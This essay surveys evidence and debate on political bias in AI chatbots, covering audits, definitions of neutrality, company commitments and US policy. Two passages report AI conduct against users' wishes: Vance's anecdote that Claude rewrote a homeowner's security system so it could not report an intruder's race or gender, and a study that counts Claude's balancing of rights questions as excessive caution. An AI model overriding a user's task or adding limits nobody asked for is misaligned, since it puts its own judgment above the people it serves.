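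### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test that seemed to show a much stronger lean. Business Today covered it on 24 June in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), and The Decoder reported the figures in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

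The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old's schoolwork. Few people ask for that, and 30 words leave little room for a second point of view. For some questions, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, most Republicans would reject the right-leaning answer. A later rerun removed these features step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

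| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row covers only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter is sensible for a test of neutrality because a one-sided answer to a question that hardly divides the public doesn't break Rozado's rule.

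So the 80% figure is a poor guide to what people see when they use ChatGPT, but it isn't meaningless. Gemini had the same 30-word limit and nearly always included both sides, so the limit made balance harder but not impossible. The Post's test may show which argument a model chooses when it has room for only one.

The rerun also used stricter scoring, which revealed a lean that the count of one-sided answers did not show. On the filtered questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's showed at least some preference for the left, though only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's took a solidly left-wing position overall. These figures are rough too, because language models from OpenAI and Anthropic did the scoring and the wording of some questions favoured the left-leaning answer.

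The 72.6% matters more to Rozado's argument than the 15.8%, because a chatbot that gives both cases and then sides with the left is still not neutral. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 often broke his rule, usually mildly, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly followed it.

The ranking of companies has changed as well. Gemini 1.5 Pro came 19th out of 20 for neutrality in Rozado's 2025 report, but its successor was the most balanced model in the Post's test. Although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, an audit of one model is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI and xAI have released newer models since June.

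### The elections of autumn 2026

Researchers tested some of those newer models during the American midterm campaign, and the results again depended on how they asked. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used OpenAI's developer interface and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

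The Princeton group's audit supports OpenAI's claim. In the last four days before the vote, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Some questions asked plainly, as a voter might, whom to vote for, and only 2 of the 576 answers to these endorsed a candidate. Convovo had found a strong preference, but ordinary users would almost never see it stated. The preference could still matter if it affects which facts an answer emphasises or what an agent does when it has to choose.

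A Swedish study also found little party bias in longer texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's parliamentary election. The texts favoured no single party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was mostly neutral, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

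Grok's results in both countries weaken one premise of the January 2025 warning, that most chatbots lean the same way. If Grok now leans right when pressed and its rivals lean left, the danger is closer to the political sorting that Rozado predicted in 2023. The Princeton audit found a small tendency towards such sorting within ChatGPT. Algorithms+Elections Project had each participant ask every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. In one case, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it on. The results are preliminary and the average shift is small, but an audit that uses a fresh account or a developer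 interface would miss it.

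## Whether neutrality can be defined, and who has adopted it, 2025 to 2026

By January 2025 Rozado had shortened his rule. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, he wrote that AI systems should stick to the facts and stay neutral on "lawful normative issues that politically divide the population". He said developers should keep them "largely agnostic on most normative topics" and have them present the range of lawful views. In 2023 he had called such views "legal" in some places and "legitimate" in others, but now he used "lawful".

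He also wanted more outside pressure on AI companies, because he thought it "suboptimal" to leave neutrality to them alone. He proposed that independent organisations continuously monitor popular systems and publish what they find. Companies should tell users which way a model leans and give a measure of the lean in its model card, the document that describes the model. Regulators could act against misleading claims of impartiality, which Rozado had earlier accused ChatGPT of making. Governments and other large buyers could set standards for transparency and bias in the systems they buy. He also called for funding interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers.

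A monitor or a buyer can't apply any of this without a working definition of neutrality, and critics doubt that there is one.

### Questions that mix facts and values

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should put a 25% tariff on imported steel. Evidence bears on who pays the tariff, how much prices rise for carmakers, and how many jobs steel mills gain and other factories lose. But someone who knew all of that would still have to decide whether a job in a steel town matters more than slightly cheaper cars for everyone, and how much a country should pay to be able to make its own steel in a war. A chatbot can follow Rozado's rule here by reporting the evidence on prices and jobs plainly, admitting where economists are unsure, and explaining why people who agree on the evidence still disagree about the tariff.

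So the rule can still apply to a mixed question, but choosing which facts to include is a harder problem. A chatbot that described the higher prices but left out the new steel jobs would favour free trade without saying anything false. Fisher, Appel and colleagues give a smaller example in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take the figure as an endorsement.

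Rozado's texts contain a partial reply. He asked for systems that are "largely" neutral, so an imperfect selection of facts does not automatically fail his standard. He had also proposed in 2023 that companies recruit reviewers from across the political spectrum, which would help because a free trader and a steelworker would notice different omissions. Neither point specifies how many facts a developer should include for each side.

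### Which views count, and where

The word "lawful" has a clear advantage over "legitimate" because AI companies don't get to decide what is lawful. But it excludes very little in the United States, where the law protects almost every political opinion, including the opinion that women should not vote. Elsewhere it may exclude too much. Rozado gives the desirability of a constitutional monarchy as an example of a normative question. In Thailand, insulting the king is a crime, so a chatbot that kept to lawful views there might have to omit much of the case against the monarchy. Rozado wrote that his 2025 analysis took a mostly American standpoint and might not apply in other regions. He was referring to his measurements, but the same caution applies to a rule based on lawfulness.

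Rozado's best reply is that his wording also requires the issue to divide the population. Women's right to vote no longer divides Americans, so a chatbot could leave out the case against it. Pollsters can measure such division, as the filter in the rerun of The Washington Post's test shows.

This makes the rule workable but ties it to current public opinion. In 1850 Americans were divided over slavery and could lawfully defend it, so a chatbot following the rule would have given a balanced account of both sides. Most people would now consider that a moral failure. Rozado's 2023 paper allowed for "justified exceptions", and a case like this would have to be one, but he never said how to recognise them.

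### What a score in the centre means

Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views in the middle are a political position too. What counts as moderate also varies between countries and, within a country, over time. Government-run healthcare, for example, is mainstream in Britain but left-wing in the United States.

Rozado observes that opposite answers can cancel out to a centre score. For example, on a ten-question test that scores each answer from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), a model with five answers at each extreme would average zero, and so would a model with ten moderate answers. The spread of the scores would distinguish them, but both models would have taken a position on every question. A model that presented both sides' arguments every time would follow Rozado's rule, but the test would have no score for its answers.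 If the tester recorded them as zeros, the neutral model would get the same scores as the moderate one.

Rozado's 2025 ranking has a related limitation. To combine his four methods, he converted each model's result into a Z-score, its distance from the average of the results in units of their spread:

Z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's result, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. The formula lets him add up measurements on different scales, but a combined score of zero means that a model is average, not that it is neutral. The ranking can therefore show only whether one model leans further left than another.

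The objection weakens the audits more than it weakens the rule. Rozado asks a chatbot to take no side, which it can do wherever the political centre is, rather than to hold centrist views. His own analysis doesn't support using a centre score as proof of neutrality.

### When accurate answers favour one party

Krugman complained about Grok that much of what Musk calls political correctness just describes reality. The same objection could apply to chatbots in general. Suppose Democrats and Republicans disagree about ten empirical questions and the evidence supports the Democrats on seven. A chatbot that answers all ten correctly will side with the Democrats seven times, so a simple count would show it leaning left. To side with each party five times, it would have to get two answers wrong.

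Rozado's rule handles this well because it puts accuracy first and requires balance only on normative questions, so the chatbot in the example has done nothing wrong. Fisher and colleagues list "Is climate change caused by human activity?" among the questions that are hard to sort, because people interpret the sorting criteria differently. Under Rozado's rule, that question is empirical no matter how many voters dispute the answer.

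The rule lacks a way to settle who decides what the evidence shows. Rozado cites research on the left-leaning politics of academics and journalists. A conservative could take that research as a reason to distrust expert findings, and would then regard the "accurate" chatbot as partisan. Rozado doesn't draw that conclusion, but if enough people do, the empirical half of the rule becomes as contested as the normative half.

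### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues go further than these objections and argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. They discuss the ideal in general and do not cite Rozado, so their paper is a challenge to his position but not a reply to him. They define neutrality as not favouring some political views over others, and give several reasons why nobody can achieve it:

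- Neutrality rests on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, so adopting it is already taking a position.
- Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger.
- Nobody can verify neutrality completely, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.
- Training text and human reviewers carry biases, and a model's answers vary by chance, so even a model that was neutral on average could lean in a particular conversation.

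The argument from tolerance is true but proves less than the paper's title suggests. Rozado openly bases his case on a value, that a public service should include everyone with lawful views, but a rule based on that value need not favour either side on tariffs or abortion. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar, that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept its basis in values like tolerance. The argument about inaction is a good objection to a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, but Rozado doesn't want that either. The technical points are the strongest, but they show only that neutrality comes in degrees, which Rozado already accepts with the word "largely".

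Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. People may prefer a chatbot with opinions, companies have free speech rights, a full list of views can overwhelm the reader, and including every side can mean including misinformation. Still, they think developers should get as close to neutrality as they can, and describe eight ways to do it.

| Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
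|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | It can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence the reader |
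| Uniform neutrality | The model responds alike to different users and comparable topics | All users may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce what people already believe |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's leanings | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users may face contradictions and unsafe systems |

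Rozado's rule is mostly reasonable pluralism, with output transparency as the fallback when a system favours a view. His 2025 recommendations add system transparency. He would reject reflective neutrality. He has also warned since 2023 that a market of partisan chatbots would polarise people, which is the main risk of relying on a diversity of systems. His disagreement with Fisher and colleagues is therefore narrower than a dispute over whether neutrality is possible. He has a preferred technique, while they want developers to choose one to suit each situation.

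They also tested which techniques models already use. For each type of question, they chose the response they thought best, then had GPT-4o classify the models' answers. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 in about 8%. Small differences between models are unreliable because GPT-4o classified its own answers as well as the other models', and two people who checked a small sample reached only 75% agreement.

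GPT-4o's good result is hard to reconcile with Rozado's 2025 ranking, where it came 17th out of 20 for neutrality. The most likely explanation is that Fisher and colleagues asked for the model's view on a disputed statement, while Rozado mostly asked it to write policy recommendations and comments on politicians. A model can learn to say "people disagree about this" when asked its opinion and still favor one side when it drafts a housing policy.

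The test also exposed a disagreement about values. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that the model should answer them directly, without balancing viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions, which the researchers counted as excessive caution. But the declaration includes rights to asylum and social security, and voters in many countries disagree about how far those rights should extend. Rozado's rule may require answers like Claude's on such questions.

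### Letting the public judge

One way to avoid having to define "legitimate" is to judge neutrality by the audience's approval. Under a definition called maximum equal approval, the most neutral answer to a contested question is the one that people on each side approve of equally, at the highest level they can share. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of one answer to a question about gun control, while 60% of each party approve of another. Average approval is 60% for both answers, but only the second is equally popular with both parties. A vague answer that annoyed everyone might get 30% approval from each party, which is also equal, but the definition rules it out because both parties approve more of the second answer.

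This fits Rozado's aim of including everyone, and it doesn't require a company to list respectable opinions. It goes wrong on empirical questions, because a true answer about vaccines, for example, might please one party much more than the other. A developer would first have to exclude those questions, using the distinction between facts and values that Rozado relies on. The developer would also have to choose the groups, which is easier in a country with two main parties than in one with eight.

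Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's study at Stanford's Hoover Institution applied a similar idea by asking Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to see a left-leaning slant, though Republicans saw a larger one. That agreement makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan grievance. But perceived slant and approval are different things, and neither directly measures whether a model breaks Rozado's rule, since people may react to a model's tone or dislike a correct fact. Fisher and colleagues point out that an answer that looks neutral from one political perspective can look biased from another.

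### What OpenAI and Anthropic adopted

OpenAI committed itself to neutrality in unusually plain terms in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company then defined bias as five kinds of behaviour:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts;
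- amplifying the political stance in the user's question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The items on opinions, one-sided coverage and refusals match what Rozado asked for in 2023. Those on dismissing and amplifying go beyond what he asked for, because they concern how the model treats the person asking. Like Rozado, OpenAI left "legitimate" undefined. It didn't mention him, but he had used multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass, which OpenAI criticised for covering only a small part of everyday use.

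OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics to measure the five behaviours. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version on immigration mentioned "racist border militarization", and another claimed that "our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded every answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly charged conservative ones.

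OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, code and other responses unrelated to politics, so the figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT leans when somebody asks about politics. The test is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the questions and the model answers, and also supplied the grader, so it is not the independent monitor that Rozado had in mind.

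The commitment is part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. One of its principles asks ChatGPT to be objective by default while leaving the user in control. OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That resembles Rozado's worry about a few companies deciding values for everyone, though OpenAI was writing about obedience to instructions rather than political answers. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The list does not name political neutrality, although honesty and human agency both give reasons for it.

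Anthropic, which makes Claude, took up the same goal while defending itself against accusations of bias. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, its chief executive, Amodei (2025), wrote that the company was making rapid progress towards "our goal of political neutrality", and added that no model from any provider is fully balanced in every reply. As evidence, he cited a January study from the Manhattan Institute that found Claude 3.5 Sonnet less biased than most major rivals. The study is clearly Rozado's, though Amodei didn't name him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked as the sixth least biased of its 20 models, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but behind Grok and some small models from Google and Meta.

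Anthropic used Rozado's measurements to defend its product, which shows that at least one leading company takes his audits seriously. It isn't evidence that he persuaded Anthropic to pursue neutrality.

Anthropic usually calls its standard even-handedness. In November 2025 it published a test that compares how well a model helps with matching requests from opposite political sides. A model could pass by writing equally good partisan essays for users on either side. Rozado's rule doesn't cover what a chatbot should do when a user wants only one side, and Anthropic's test fills that gap sensibly.

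### Washington's version

The US government has used its buying power much as Rozado recommended. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts or evaluations. In December the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies how to write the principles into contracts.

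The two principles closely resemble the two halves of Rozado's rule, and the exception for visible judgments resembles his duty to declare. But the order doesn't cite him, and the resemblance alone can't show that he influenced it. The order also differs from his argument in an important way, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. A neutral rule would apply equally to a chatbot that had learned its owner's conservative views.

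Vice President JD Vance raised the same issue on 1 December 2026 in a speech at Samford University in Alabama. webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes him saying that the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely progressive and extremely secular. He warned that they would embed their worldview in every answer unless they were accountable to the public. As an example, he said Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender.

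If that account is accurate, it describes the kind of harm Rozado feared from AI agents, but one anecdote can't show how common such behaviour is. Vance also reasoned from the developers' beliefs to the models' answers, while Rozado has repeatedly written that a political lean need not be deliberate and that its sources are uncertain. Vance did not mention Rozado in the reported remarks.

Reactions followed party lines. Larry Ward, who runs a technology firm, agreed with Vance in KTRH's *Biased Bots* (2026) and argued that a wider variety of sources and viewpoints would make chatbots more objective. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Vance had made an exception for Musk, the one man "who's been caught doing it". The history of Grok's instructions supports Molloy on this point, so the exception is unjustified, but the objection doesn't refute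 Vance's general concern about AI companies shaping what people read.

Vance called biased chatbots a threat to free speech. A slanted answer may mislead people, but it doesn't stop them from speaking, and a law requiring companies to give balanced answers could restrict speech more directly. Fisher and colleagues warn that such regulation might infringe the companies' First Amendment rights. Rozado's proposals for disclosure, outside monitoring and purchasing standards carry less of that risk because they let a company sell a partisan chatbot as long as it doesn't pretend the chatbot is neutral.
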